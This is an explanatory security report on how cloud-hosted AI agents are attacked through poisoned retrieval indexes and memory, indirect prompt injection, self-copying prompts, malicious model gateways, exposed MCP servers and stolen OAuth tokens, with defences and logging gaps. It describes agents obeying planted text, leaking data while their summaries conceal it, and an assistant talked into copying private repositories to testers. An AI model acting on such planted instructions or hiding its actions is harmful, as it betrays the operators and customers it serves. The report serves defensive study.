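This risk applies to companies that run their own copies of models. The invented shop uses a model that AWS hosts, so its account contains no model file to overwrite. An intruder in the account could at most switch the agent to a different model, and the change would show up in the agent's settings.

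## How attackers change what an agent retrieves and remembers

An intruder in the shop's account may be able to alter what the model reads, though not the model itself. The refund agent looks up the refund policy each time it serves a customer, and an agent with memory also reads records of earlier sessions. Changing these texts can change the agent's decisions even though its prompt, code and model remain as the shop approved them.

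Almost all the evidence comes from laboratory experiments, most of which study an outsider who can only send the agent something to read. An intruder who can write to the agent's documents or memory has an easier task.

### How a document reaches the prompt

A model can read only a limited amount of text at once, so the agent's program selects passages for it. The shop must first prepare its documents in a process called ingestion. Software splits each document into passages, and an embedding model turns each passage into a vector, a long list of numbers. Passages with similar meanings get similar vectors. The software stores the vectors and the passages in an index.

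When a customer reports a broken kettle, the embedding model turns the agent's search text into a vector too. The index compares this vector, q, with each stored vector, d, often by cosine similarity, q·d / (|q||d|), which is close to 1 when the vectors point in nearly the same direction. The program puts the highest-scoring passages into the prompt. The score measures how closely a passage matches the search, not whether the passage is true or who wrote it.

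The text in an agent's memory comes from its own sessions. *MemoryDojo* (Yang, Bullwinkel and colleagues, 2026) describes a cycle in which the program retrieves relevant records before a session, the agent does its work, and the memory system then writes new records. Depending on the design, the memory system may store a summary, extracted facts, a successful series of steps or the original text.

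When an agent saves a false statement to memory, the record of where it came from can be lost. In an example from Yang and colleagues, an email falsely claims that the user wants outgoing invoices forwarded to a certain address. An agent without memory might leak one invoice, but an agent that stores the claim as the user's preference might forward every later invoice as well.

### What write access adds

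Indirect prompt injection works because models don't reliably distinguish the operator's instructions from outside content in the same prompt. An outsider who plants text can't be sure that the agent will read it and give it more weight than the shop's own documents.

An intruder who can edit the refund policy avoids both problems. The document keeps its name and location, and the new text reaches customers after the next ingestion.

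With write access to the index, the intruder can change the stored passage without changing the document. The agent then reads the false version, while an employee who opens the policy sees the correct one. The intruder could also store a passage under a vector computed from some other text, so that the agent retrieves it for refund questions regardless of its content. Re-ingesting all documents might undo these changes, but re-ingesting only those that have changed might not.

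An intruder who can write directly to memory bypasses the agent's decision about what to save. *When Agents Remember Too Much* (Torres, Shrestha and Misra, 2026) assumes that nobody can tamper with the memory store directly. That is reasonable for the outside attacker in the paper, but it fails in a cloud account where another identity can write to the store, as Torkura's test on AgentCore showed.

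### Stealing a knowledge base and altering it

Two of the eight Bedrock attacks that XM Cyber described in The Hacker News concern knowledge bases. The first targets the source of the documents. An attacker with read access to the storage bucket can copy the documents without going through the model or its guardrails. An attacker who can retrieve and decrypt the right secret also gets the credentials Bedrock uses to sign in to connected services, such as Microsoft's document-sharing service SharePoint. XM Cyber warns that attackers could use these credentials to reach Active Directory, which many companies use to manage staff accounts.

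So far, the attacker has only stolen data. To falsify the refund policy, the attacker would need write permission on the bucket that stores it, and XM Cyber does not discuss that permission for this attack.

The second attack targets the store that holds the index, which for some companies is an outside database such as Pinecone or Redis Enterprise Cloud. According to XM Cyber, an attacker can obtain the database's address and API key through the knowledge base's settings, and then has full administrative access to the index. Permission to view the settings may not be enough, because the attacker also needs access to credentials and a network route to the database. Administrative access would let the attacker alter the index as well as steal it, although XM Cyber does not describe altering one.

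In a hypothetical case that Parizer and Peleg of Varonis built for a conference, a company runs an agent on Kubernetes, a system for managing containers. The agent reaches its model through LiteLLM and retrieves SharePoint documents through a knowledge base. The knowledge base's role needs access to the secret that holds the SharePoint credentials, but other identities can read it too, such as the agent's service account or the role of the machines the agent runs on. Criminals compromised LiteLLM twice in 2026, and an attacker who did so at this company might use one of these identities to fetch the secret.

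The damage depends on what the SharePoint credentials allow. If they include write access, the attacker can falsify documents in SharePoint itself, where AWS permissions don't apply. Parizer and Peleg recommend adding explicit denies to the policy of the secret that holds these credentials. These can block every identity except the knowledge base's role, even identities granted access elsewhere in the account.

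### When a planted record causes an action

A planted record causes an action only if the program retrieves it, the model follows it, and the agent has a suitable tool it is allowed to use. An outsider who targets memory must also get the record stored. *Transferable End-to-End Optimization for Indirect Long-Term Memory Poisoning in LLM Agents* (2026) therefore measures storage, retrieval and use separately. If the program retrieves a record in half of the relevant sessions and the model follows it in 60% of those, the attack works in at most 30% of the relevant sessions.

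In the leaked-key example, the intruder changes only a few sentences of the refund policy so that it grants refunds on request. The passage keeps nearly the same vector, so it still comes up when customers ask for refunds. An outsider's new document would have to compete with existing passages to be retrieved, and its wording could matter a great deal. In one test in *Here Comes The AI Worm* (Cohen, Bitton and Nassi, 2024), a planted email that opened with a description of the company came up in 77.1% of searches, compared with 19.5% for one that opened with a greeting.

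The shop's help page might still say that goods must be damaged, so the model might receive both rules. *ToxicRAG* (2026) describes an earlier attack, CorruptRAG, that deals with such conflicts by planting a document that labels the true answer outdated. The intruder could add a similar line to the policy, or edit the help page as well.

Little in the false policy would lead the model to reject it. The system prompt tells the agent to follow the refund policy, and the false version contains no order to ignore that prompt. Training a model to disregard commands in retrieved text would not help much here, because the agent has to use the policy to do its job.

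An intruder who edits the policy can only make the agent do what its tools allow. The gateway's €200 rule still applies, and the agent cannot send out customer records if it has no tool for that, however the policy is worded. The shop could also have the refund function check the warehouse's records for a returned parcel, so that the payment depends on a fact the intruder cannot change by editing the policy.

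### TrendAI's tickets and passports

TrendAI studies a form of indirect prompt injection in which planted text makes an agent use its authorised tools for the attacker's purposes. Park calls this return-to-tool in *Pwning Agentic AI Part I*. TrendAI's *Pwning Agentic AI Part II* reports the original tests, all in laboratory set-ups. One used the doctored ticket that made an agent publish authentication tokens. That attack relied on a flaw in a database connector distributed by Docker. TrendAI reported the flaw to Docker on 28 January 2026, and Docker confirmed it two days later and later removed the connector.

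In a second test, a support ticket made an agent encrypt every customer's email address with the database's encryption function. The agent then set the ticket's priority, as it was supposed to, and its closing message mentioned only the priority. The researchers needed seven versions of the ticket to make the attack reliable. They reproduced it on six models, including Claude Opus 4.1 and GPT-4.1, all of which newer models have since replaced.

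The third test imitated a bank's identity check. Software read the text from a customer's passport image, and an agent copied the details into a database. Hidden text in the image, worded as an audit note, instructed the agent to fill one field with details from other recent passports. The agent did so, and the website showed those details to the attacker for confirmation. TrendAI blames the difference in privileges between the customer, who could see only one record, and the agent, which could read and write the whole database.

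The researchers then generated 200 variants of the hidden text and tested each on 13 models, for 2,600 runs (TrendAI, 2026). The report plots the outcomes by model and text, but its prose gives no success rates and does not define partial success. It states only that most major vendors had at least one model that fully or partially leaked data in response to at least one text.

By that standard, a single partial leak in 200 attempts counts against a vendor. TrendAI's later overview reports "full or partial success against nearly every vendor". This means the weakness is widespread, but it doesn't show how often an attack works.

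*How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) gives better figures, from a public competition in which 464 people made about 272,000 attempts against 13 models in 41 scenarios. To succeed, an attack usually had to trigger a harmful action and keep any sign of it out of the agent's final answer. In total, 8,648 attempts succeeded, with success rates from 0.5% for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. Newer models have since superseded both.

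Contestants could see the conversation and knew exactly which tool call they had to cause, so Dziemian and colleagues treat the rates as an upper bound for single-turn attacks. Even a 0.5% rate, or one success in 200 attempts, may be enough for someone who can file tickets for free.

The most dependable defences in TrendAI's *Pwning Agentic AI Part III* don't rely on the model. For example, a database rule that gives the agent access only to the current customer's rows would have prevented the passport leak, whatever instructions the hidden text contained. TrendAI also recommends that a person review the actual tool call before approving unusual operations. The agent's own summary is not enough for this review, as the encryption test shows.

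### Experiments on poisoned retrieval and memory

Experiments on retrieval usually test whether planted passages can make a model give a wrong answer. *TRIS* (Munir, Ononto et al., 2026) tests a filter against an attack that plants a handful of passages. The filter compares passages using a second embedding model, looks for the typical structure of attack text and has a language model check for consistency. On three sets of questions, it cut the attack's success rate from 67% to 3%, from 87% to 14% and from 64% to 4%. A stronger attack, which exploits the internals of the retrieval model, still succeeded in 27.8% of cases on one set, down from about 74%.

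The filter might be less effective against the falsified refund policy, which reads like any other policy. If the intruder also changes the help page, no other passage contradicts the false policy.

Torres and colleagues tested attacks on memory by sending disguised emails to five kinds of agent running on four models. One email claimed that a colleague's address had changed, so that the agent would later write to the attacker instead. On average, the agents stored the planted information about 98% of the time, and it took effect in a later task about 60% of the time. Combining stricter rules on what to save with a check on retrieved records greatly reduced the attack's success.

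Other experiments found similar weaknesses:

- In *MemPoison* (2026), poisoned memory shifted between 55% and 67% of responses towards the attacker's goal across ten agents. Memory that kept passages whole was the most vulnerable, and memory that broke them into separate facts was less so.
- Yang and colleagues planted a single item in a tool's output and followed its effects through later tasks. All five memory systems they tested were susceptible, and tailoring the text to the system raised the attack's success by roughly 2% to 31%.
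- Jiang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *AgentLAB*, allowed up to 12 attack turns and succeeded in 34.6% to 67.3% of cases, depending on which of six models the agent used.

Jiang and colleagues also found that an agent can resist planted commands and still act on false memories. Claude Sonnet 4.5 never carried out a task they injected through outside content, but poisoned memories worked on it in 38.8% of cases. These memories posed as the user's preferences, which an agent has good reason to respect. Repeating the user's request at each step cut Claude's rate to 8.1% but GPT-4o's only from 63.3% to 56.8%. A detector for malicious instructions helped GPT-4o more, halving its rate while lowering Claude's only to 32.7%.

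These percentages depend heavily on the set-up. *Memory Poisoning Attack and Defense on Memory Based LLM-Agents* (2026) criticises an earlier study for relying largely on idealised conditions. That study reported that over 95% of planted records got into memory. This figure hardly matters for an intruder who writes to the store directly. The rates at which agents retrieve and follow the records are more relevant, and lower.

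Poisoned memory can also be hard to clean up. Yang and colleagues distinguish persistence, where the agent keeps retrieving the original record, from propagation, where the agent acts on the record and saves an account of what it did. In the second case, deleting the original record leaves the saved accounts in place.

### Prompts that copy themselves

Cohen and colleagues designed a prompt that spreads from one email assistant to another. It contains a jailbreak, an instruction to copy the whole text into the reply, and a harmful task such as listing private details from other emails. The recipient's assistant stores the email, later retrieves it while drafting another message, and copies the prompt into the draft. Once the user sends that message, the next recipient's assistant stores it too.

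The spread depends on the assistants accepting messages from other people, automatically adding new messages to the store they search, communicating with other assistants of the same kind, and using retrieved content to write what they send. A search must also retrieve the prompt, and the model must both obey and reproduce it.

The researchers tested this in a laboratory with 2,000 publicly available emails from 20 employees of Enron, a bankrupt energy company. When the assistant gave the model 20 emails as context, the attack succeeded in about 20% of replies and expanded drafts. But each employee's store held only 101 emails, so the model received about a fifth of the mailbox each time. In a real mailbox with thousands of messages, the assistant would probably retrieve the planted email much less often.

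Once retrieved, the prompt kept copying itself and leaking data in more than 90% of tests up to the 11th assistant in a chain, then became less reliable. This version was better suited to embarrassing people than to stealing from them, because the leaked details went to whoever received the next email rather than to the attacker.

The version of *Here Comes the AI Worm* presented at the ACM CCS security conference (Cohen, 2025) reports that each compromised assistant reached 20 new ones within one to three days. This and the earlier version are the same work, though TrendAI's overview lists them as two studies. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) concludes that the work shows such spread is feasible, not that it has happened on public email systems. A later attack in *AgentWorm* (2026) spread between agents running OpenClaw, a widely used agent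 program, without relying on email assistants.

Cohen and colleagues reported their findings to OpenAI, Google and LangChain, whose software they had used, but mentioned no response. Their defence looks for long overlaps between what the model reads and what it writes. It caught every self-copying prompt in the main test and raised a false alarm for about one in 66 ordinary emails. Storing only emails from known senders would also slow the spread, but the assistant would have fewer emails to retrieve.

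If several of the shop's agents share a knowledge base, an intruder in the cloud account can reach them all by editing one policy in it, and may not need a prompt that copies itself. Self-copying matters more when each agent has its own knowledge base. The refund agent as described doesn't add customers' messages to its knowledge base, so a prompt in a complaint could not spread through it. Such a prompt might be able to spread if the shop turned on memory and let its agents message one another.

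## How model gateways, tool servers and access tokens carry a compromise into other systems

Many agents depend on companies other than their cloud provider. One company may relay an agent's requests to a model, another may host its tools, and a third may store the customer records it reads. An attacker who breaks into one of these companies can reach agents without breaking into the cloud accounts where they run. An attacker who breaks into a company that runs agents can also use the agents' access to get into its customers' systems, as happened on a large scale in August 2025 with Drift, an AI chat agent.

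### How a model gateway can change a tool call

A model gateway, also called a router or relay, passes requests and responses between agents and model providers. (The gateway that enforces the invented shop's €200 limit is a tool gateway, which is a different kind.) Companies use model gateways to reach many models through one address and to keep their provider keys in one place. Some run their own, often with LiteLLM. Others use an outside service, perhaps because it charges less than the provider or sells models they cannot buy directly in their country.

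The gateway can read this traffic even though it is encrypted in transit. It ends the agent's encrypted connection and opens a second one to the provider, according to *The Proxy Knows Too Much* (Xie, Wu and colleagues, 2026). Between the two connections, it holds everything in readable form, including the prompt, the tools' results, any passwords in the traffic and the model's tool calls. The agent's program and the provider both treat the messages they receive as unaltered. Neither can check, because no provider cryptographically protects its responses all the way to the customer, according to *Your Agent Is Mine* (Liu, Shou and colleagues, 2026).

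Suppose the shop's agent reached its model through a gateway that an attacker controlled. A customer reports the broken kettle, and the model requests a €45 refund. The model gateway adds a second tool call to the response, for a €199 refund on an accomplice's order. The agent's program makes both calls, and the tool gateway approves them because each refund is below €200. The refund function then sends them to the payment service with the shop's valid key. The results return through the same model gateway, which removes the result of the second refund, so the model tells the customer only that €45 is on its way.

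Better instructions or training would not prevent this, because the change happens after the model produces its response. A filter at the provider would check only the original response. The shop could find the extra refund in the records of its own tools, which do not pass through the model gateway.

An attacker who doesn't own the agent's gateway could still break into it, or redirect the agent's requests to an address they control, as some AgentCore configurations allow.

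### How many gateways misbehave

Liu and colleagues tested 428 gateways. They bought access to 28 through the Chinese marketplaces Taobao and Xianyu and through shops hosted by Shopify, and collected 400 free ones from public online communities. They found that:

- nine gateways, one paid and eight free, injected malicious code into responses;
- two used triggers to evade detection;
- 17 touched AWS credentials that the researchers had planted as bait;
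- one took cryptocurrency from a wallet after the researchers exposed its private key.

These gateways were live services, but the misbehaviour affected only the researchers' own accounts. About 2% of the sample injected code. The true share could be higher, because a gateway can wait for a particular tool name, keyword or number of requests before it changes anything, and a short test may never trigger it. The sample consists largely of free services, so the figure is weak evidence about gateways that companies run themselves or buy from established suppliers.

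A coding agent may read a file that contains an AWS key and send the key to the model as part of the conversation. A model gateway that copies the key gives its operator initial access to the customer's cloud account.

Even a gateway with an honest operator can expose its customers if it relies on stolen keys or on someone else's badly secured gateway. Liu and colleagues tested this in two experiments. In one, strangers used a leaked OpenAI key to generate 100 million tokens (the pieces of text that models process). In the other, weakly configured decoy gateways drew traffic totaling two billion billed tokens, which included 440 sessions of OpenAI's coding agent Codex and exposed 99 credentials. In 401 sessions, the agent was set to act without asking for approval. The operator of such a decoy could have changed the commands those agents ran.

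In a later study, *What the Middleman Delivers*, Wu, Zhao and colleagues (2026) tested 20 gateways that sold access to GPT-6 Astra, Claude Opus 5 or both. They screened 3,332 responses to ordinary requests for code and set-up instructions and found no confirmed injections.

This is consistent with the earlier result. If 2.1% of gateways inject code, a random sample of 20 would contain no such gateway about 65% of the time. The two samples also came from different parts of the market. Wu and colleagues required an English interface and payment by card or PayPal, which excluded many of the kinds of seller that Liu and colleagues had tested. They also sent isolated requests, with no agent running tools and no credentials to steal, so an attack that waits for either would not have started.

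In the first round of tests by Wu and colleagues, four gateways returned tool calls even though the request had disabled tools. None did so when the researchers repeated the tests 11 to 18 days later. Malice or a fault in converting requests between formats could explain this equally well, but in either case an agent that ran such a call would do something its developer had ruled out. The developer can prevent this by having the agent's own program reject calls to disabled tools.

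Five gateways also reported between 4,200 and 60,000 more input tokens than the official service for identical requests. The gateways may have added text to the prompts or just counted tokens differently. Customers can't tell which, because they don't see what the gateway sends to the provider.

### Whether agents carry out the altered calls

In July 2026, Fu, Li and colleagues published *Where Is the Cost of Third-Party API Routers in Agentic Software Development?*, a laboratory study of what happens when an agent receives an altered response from a model gateway. They built a gateway that replayed recorded model responses and altered one in each run. They tested Claude Code, Codex, Cursor and OpenCode, each on three real programming tasks in an isolated environment.

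The researchers wrote 400 malicious tool calls, such as commands that steal credentials or install harmful packages, and inserted them into responses in four ways. The crudest replaced the whole response with the malicious call. The second left the response intact and added the call at the end. The third also rewrote the accompanying explanation so that the call seemed to be part of the task.

The fourth method generated a new response with two copies of the same model. One copy received only the task, while the other also received the genuine answer, the malicious call and an instruction to include the call. The gateway chose each token from a mixture of the two copies' predictions, weighted 75% toward the second. The resulting text has no visible join between the genuine and malicious parts.

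Across all four methods, none of the agents blocked any of the malicious calls in 1,200 runs for each combination of agent and method. In one run, an agent fixing a bug in a code-checking tool downloaded an unrelated script from the internet and ran it.

This result is unsurprising because the agents were in modes that approve every action, but they also failed in stricter modes. Claude Code's planning mode is supposed to be read-only, but only an instruction in the prompt imposed that restriction, so the program still ran a call that the gateway had inserted. Some agents ask a model to review risky actions, but those requests went through the same gateway, which could have tampered with them too. Fu and colleagues left out Claude Code's default mode, which repeatedly asks a person for approval, so the study doesn't show whether an attentive developer would have stopped the calls.

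In a comparison of four models, the injected calls lowered the task completion rate by 0.9 to 7.3 percentage points, so a developer who checked only whether tasks were completed might not notice them.

Two added defences partly helped. A list of approved internet domains and packages blocked 31% to 44% of the malicious calls. A separate reviewing model, which the researchers contacted directly instead of through the gateway, blocked 39% to 64%, depending on the model and the method of attack. Both defences also stopped legitimate work, and about half of the calls blocked by the worst reviewer were harmless.

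The exact rates depend on three tasks and a hand-written set of attacks, with each combination run only once. The broader finding is more reliable, because an agent's program carries out the tool calls it receives and cannot recognise one that the model never made. Xie and colleagues propose a gateway that handles traffic inside sealed hardware, so that customers can verify its software before sending anything.

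### What an MCP server can do to the agents that use it

An MCP server supplies an agent's tools and the descriptions of them that go into the prompt. When the model requests a tool, the server runs it and returns the result. Many servers connect models to an outside service, so they need credentials for that service (Trail of Bits, *Insecure credential storage plagues MCP*, 2025).

The agent accepts the descriptions and results without checking them, and the outside service accepts the server's credentials. The server may also accept connections from anyone. Since March 2025, the protocol has supported sign-in through OAuth, a common standard for granting access, but it does not require sign-in.

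An attacker who controls an MCP server can return false results, hide instructions in them, collect the keys that agents send, or make a tool do something other than what the agent requested. TrendAI's *Update on Exposed MCP Servers* gives a hypothetical example in which an agent asks a server to deploy a new version of a company's website. The server does so but adds a second program that copies data out, and the user never learns of it. The replaced refund function in the shop worked in much the same way but served only one agent. A popular MCP server may serve agents at many companies, and all of them would receive the altered tool at the address they already use.

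An attacker may not need to take over the server if its owner has left it open to the internet. TrendAI found 1,467 exposed servers, up from 492 in July 2025. Seventy hosts offered a tool for running database queries, 39 offered an agent memory system, and at least three servers appeared to give access to patients' medical records.

TrendAI's later overview gives the same total and says that all 1,467 had "zero authentication". The original report states that the first 492 had neither sign-in nor encryption, but only implies this for the larger group through the comparison.

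Other scans give very different totals. SiliconANGLE (2025) reported in December that Bitsight, a company that rates security risks, had found roughly 1,000 servers without access controls. Censys' *MCP Servers on the Internet* counted 12,520 reachable services on 28 April 2026 and more than 21,000 on 6 May. Much of that rise probably reflects a scan that was still under way, because Censys, which maps devices on the internet, had started looking for MCP servers only on 24 April.

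The Censys figure is also broader because it covers every service that answered and listed what it offered, including some that may be public on purpose, such as news feeds. Censys did not run the tools, so it could not tell whether they would have worked for a stranger. Its breakdown is more useful than its total, and includes 1,056 services for querying databases, 687 for controlling computers and nine for processing payments. About 90 servers had tools with names like "run_command".

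Some entries may be traps or demonstrations. One server that described itself as a company's production system seemed to offer API keys, but Censys concluded it was probably a decoy.

MCP servers endanger cloud accounts because of the credentials they hold. TrendAI examined the code of more than 19,000 MCP servers and found recommendations to keep secrets in unprotected files in 48% of them. It also found two flaws, both rated 9.8 out of 10 for severity, in an unofficial MCP server for AWS. The flaws let an attacker run commands on the server's machine, and the attacker could then request the machine's credentials from the metadata service, as in the attacks on agent platforms. TrendAI describes this last step as a scenario and reports no real case of it.

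### A hosting service with 3,000 applications

Smithery is a registry of MCP servers that also hosts many of them. In June 2025, researchers at GitGuardian, which sells tools for finding leaked credentials, showed that an attacker could have taken over all the servers Smithery hosted. They tested the live service and do not mention asking for permission first.

Anyone who wants Smithery to host a server submits the code and a configuration file that names the folder to build from. Smithery did not check that this folder was inside the submission, so the researchers could name the folder one level up, which was the home directory of the account that ran the builds. Their build instructions then sent its contents to them.

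One of the files contained a token for Fly.io, the cloud company where Smithery ran the servers. The build system needed the token only to store container images, but the token also let its holder run commands on any machine in Smithery's Fly.io account. The account held 3,243 applications, most of them MCP servers.

GitGuardian ran a harmless command on one machine to confirm this, then recorded the traffic arriving at one server. A client's request contained an API key for the search service Brave. The same method could have captured the keys of thousands of other clients. An attacker could also have changed the responses that any of the servers sent to the agents using them, though GitGuardian did not try this.

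The researchers reported the problem on 13 June. Smithery acknowledged it the same day, replaced the token the next day and finished the repair on 15 June. GitGuardian found no evidence that anyone had exploited the flaw. It added that most MCP servers use permanent API keys instead of OAuth, so a thief could have kept using stolen keys until their owners replaced them.

### Salesloft Drift

OAuth lets one application use another on someone's behalf without knowing their password. For example, a company may want its chat agent to save conversations in Salesforce, where many businesses keep their customer records. An administrator approves the connection, and Salesforce issues the agent an access token. Usually the agent also gets a refresh token, which it can exchange for new access tokens when the old ones expire.

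Salesforce accepts the token as proof that the request comes from the approved application. The company relies on the application's maker to keep the token safe. A thief who copies the token normally needs neither a password nor a second sign-in step, because the administrator has already approved the connection.

Drift was an application of this kind. It chatted with visitors to companies' websites, and its maker, Salesloft, stored the tokens that connected it to each customer's other software. According to The Record's *Salesloft*, an attacker had access to a Salesloft account on GitHub from March to June 2025. In that time, the attacker downloaded several repositories, added a guest user, set up workflows (automated jobs) and explored the systems behind Drift and Salesloft's own product.

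Salesloft, which hired Google's Mandiant to investigate, says the attacker then got into Drift's AWS environment and took the OAuth tokens for customers' connections.

In the next stage, from 8 to 18 August, the attacker used the tokens to query customers' Salesforce records, according to Google's findings in *Widespread Data Theft Targets Salesforce Instances via Salesloft Drift* (Larsen, Lin and colleagues, 2025). The attacker first counted records of several types, such as accounts and support cases, then exported large amounts of data. They deleted the query jobs afterwards, but the logs survived.

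Google believes the attacker mainly wanted credentials. After each theft, they searched the data for AWS keys, passwords and tokens for the data service Snowflake. Support cases can contain such secrets because customers paste in logs and settings when they ask for help. Cloudflare, an internet infrastructure company and one of the victims, found 104 of its own API tokens in the stolen data. It saw no sign of misuse but replaced them all.

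On 20 August, Salesloft and Salesforce cancelled all of Drift's Salesforce tokens. Google published its findings on 26 August. Two days later, it confirmed that the attacker had also stolen tokens for Drift's email connection and had used them on 9 August to read mail in a very small number of Google Workspace accounts. This contradicted Salesloft's earlier statement that customers who did not connect Drift to Salesforce were unaffected. Google cancelled the email tokens too and advised customers to treat every token stored in Drift as compromised. Salesloft later took Drift offline and replaced the credentials it managed. Customers who had connected Drift with their own API keys had to cancel those keys themselves.

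The best figure for the number of victims comes from Austin Larsen, who co-wrote Google's report and told The Record that Google knew of at least 700. Google was more cautious in a statement to The Hacker News (2025), referring to over 700 "potentially impacted" organisations. They included security companies such as Palo Alto Networks, Zscaler and Tenable.

CyberScoop's *Salesloft Drift security incident started with undetected GitHub access* reports that Salesloft had not explained how the attacker entered GitHub or AWS, or why the tokens were stored there. Mandiant's *M-Trends 2026* (2026) describes a common pattern that would fit the incident. Attackers get into a code repository, search it automatically for credentials, use these to enter the production cloud, and find customers' tokens there. Mandiant does not say that this happened at Salesloft.

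Of the real intrusions described so far, this one comes closest to a complete cloud-to-agent path. The attacker moved from a development environment into a production cloud account, and from there to an agent's access to hundreds of other organisations. They used that access themselves and did not need to change Drift's instructions, send it a message or have its model decide anything. The theft would have worked just as well if Drift had contained no AI. The known result was stolen data. Google reports no changes to customers' records, and there is no sign of actions such as false refunds.

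### Whose credential the attacker used

These cases differ in whose authority the attacker borrowed and in what the system at the other end could see.

| Case | Kind of evidence | Credential used | What accepted it | Could the receiver have told? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model gateway adds a tool call (Liu and colleagues; Fu and colleagues) | Real gateways tested with researchers' accounts; laboratory study | The agent's own, used by the agent | The agent's program, then its tools | Not from the credential or the sender. A limit on what the call may do could stop it |
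| Model gateway copies a cloud key (Liu and colleagues) | Real gateways, planted keys | The customer's AWS key | AWS | Perhaps, if the key normally came from other addresses |
| Stranger uses an open MCP server (TrendAI; Censys) | Internet scans; Censys ran no tools | The server's own, for the service behind it | That outside service | Probably not. The request comes from the usual server |
| Hosting service takeover (GitGuardian) | Test on a live service | Smithery's Fly.io token | Fly.io | Perhaps. The build system had no need to run commands on the servers |
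| Salesloft Drift (Google; Salesloft) | Real intrusion | Tokens issued to Drift | Salesforce and Google Workspace | Yes, with the right logs and a record of Drift's normal behaviour |

The attackers in the Drift case used genuine tokens, but their traffic was unusual. Some of it came through Tor, a network that hides where a connection starts, and some came from programs with unfamiliar names, such as "Salesforce-Multi-Org-Fetcher". A customer that knew how Drift normally connected could have spotted this. But Cloudflare learned of the theft from Salesforce and Salesloft on 23 August, according to CyberInsider, five days after the known thefts ended.

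Mandiant recommends tokens that work only from a trusted device or location, much like the ones Google now issues to agents on its own platform. Such restrictions might not have been enough at Drift, because the attacker was inside the AWS environment that held the tokens and might have been able to send requests from there.

They would not help against a malicious model gateway. The agent sends the altered request itself, from its usual machine and with its usual credential, so the receiving system can judge the request only by its content. The shop would again need its refund function to check for earlier refunds and returned parcels.

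## Why security teams have trouble seeing these paths

The Drift thefts left unusual entries in customers' Salesforce logs, but an altered refund may leave none. Evidence of a problem is spread across several records that different people keep. Some of those records exist only if the shop has turned them on.

### The records of one altered refund

Suppose the intruder with the leaked developer key has rewritten the shop's refund policy, and an accomplice has used the new policy to get a €180 refund for a coffee grinder without returning it. The table lists what the shop could find afterwards if it had kept AWS's default logging settings as of autumn 2026.

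| Record | On by default? | What it would show | What could link it to other records |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cloud configuration log | Yes | Configuration calls made with the stolen credentials, and probably the start of the ingestion that loaded the new policy, but not the edit to the file | Identity, network address, time |
| File access log | No | The role that maintains documents overwrote the refund policy | File name and version |
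| Build log | Yes, in the build service | Nothing, because nobody released any code | None |
| Model request log | No | The whole prompt, including the false rule, and the model's request for a €180 refund | Request ID; a customer or session number only if the shop adds one |
| Tool log | No, apart from what the shop's refund function writes itself | A permitted call to the refund function | Order number, if the function writes it down |
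| Payment record | Yes, at the payment company | €180 returned to a card at the request of someone with the shop's key | Order number, payment reference |

An investigator who starts from the payment can use the order number to find the call to the refund function. To find the prompt behind that call, which contains the false rule, the investigator needs a conversation ID that appears in both logs. To learn who wrote the rule, the investigator also needs the name and version of the file it came from, and a file access record that matches both. That record gives the role, time and network address of the edit. With these details, the investigator may be able to trace the edit through the configuration log to the developer's key.

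If one of these identifiers is missing, the investigator has to match entries by time, which is easy with three refunds a day but much harder with three a minute. Even the complete chain shows only that a role meant for editing documents edited one. Someone still has to compare the new policy with the one the managers approved.

### What AWS, Google and Microsoft record by default

CloudTrail is AWS's general record of activity in an account. It automatically records management events, which are mostly control-plane operations. Customers have to enable data events, which cover the data plane, and pay extra for them. AWS's *What are the differences between data events and management events in CloudTrail?* lists two kinds of data event that matter for the refund: changes to files in storage buckets and calls to Lambda functions.

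The division is less clear for AI services. AWS's *Monitor Amazon Bedrock API calls using CloudTrail*, in the October 2026 version for its European Sovereign Cloud, says that CloudTrail records most direct calls to a Bedrock model by default. But customers must turn on data events to record calls to a Bedrock agent, searches of a knowledge base, runs of a flow, and uses of a stored prompt or guardrail. They must also turn on data events for AWS's AgentCore gateway, where the shop enforces its €200 rule.

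By default, customers can look up only recent CloudTrail events. To keep a lasting record, they have to create what AWS calls a trail. If the shop discovers the fraud in its annual accounts, the entries from the week of the break-in may be gone.

CloudTrail also leaves out the conversation with the model. Bedrock can store this in a separate log, which was off by default in September 2026, according to AWS's *Monitor model invocation using CloudWatch Logs and Amazon S3*. When a customer turns it on, Bedrock saves the requests and responses of all supported calls in one account and region, but only if they go through the bedrock-runtime endpoint. Calls through another endpoint, bedrock-mantle, don't appear in this log, although AWS's *Monitor bedrock-mantle API calls using CloudTrail* describes a CloudTrail record of them. A developer who switched the shop's agent to bedrock-mantle could therefore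 stop its prompts from being logged without noticing.

AgentCore can also produce traces, which record the steps an agent takes to handle a request. According to AWS, customers have to complete a one-time setup before they can view traces, and they have to turn on tracing for a memory store when they create it.

Some records are ambiguous even when customers have enabled them. If the shop's guardrail and one imposed by its parent company both check a message, the CloudTrail event lists both guardrails and both results but does not show which result belongs to which guardrail. When the model streams a reply piece by piece, it produces two events with the same name, so an investigator who counts both will overestimate how often someone called the model.

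As of 2025, Google Cloud and Microsoft's Azure divided their logs in a similar way. Google Cloud always recorded administrative changes, but outside BigQuery, customers had to enable most records of data access. Azure automatically recorded management operations, but it collected a resource's detailed logs only after the customer chose a destination for them.

With these defaults, a company that never thought about logging its agent has a fairly good record of changes to the agent's settings and almost no record of what the agent read or did. The defaults are defensible, because data events are numerous and a log of prompts is a second copy of whatever customers have told the agent, which the shop then has to protect.

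### Valid credentials and approved tools

Security software often looks for signs of an outsider, such as a sign-in from a new country or a connection to an unknown server. An agent acting for an attacker uses its own credentials and approved tools, so it may show none of these signs.

Mandiant ran an authorised test at an unnamed company that used an AI assistant to manage its code repositories and build pipelines. Help Net Security's *One runaway AI agent racked up a $50,000 cloud bill* reports that the testers convinced the assistant it was taking part in an authorised security test and gave it an access token for an outside GitHub repository they controlled. The assistant copied sensitive internal repositories to it, and the company's controls allowed the transfer because GitHub was an approved domain.

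The company's developers may well send code to GitHub every day, and a network log that records only domain names can't distinguish their traffic from the theft. The theft differed in its destination account and token, so the company would have needed a record of those, or a rule limiting the assistant to the company's own accounts. The testers worked through conversation and had no access to the cloud, but an intruder who had rewritten the assistant's instructions could have caused the same transfer and left the same entries in the network log.

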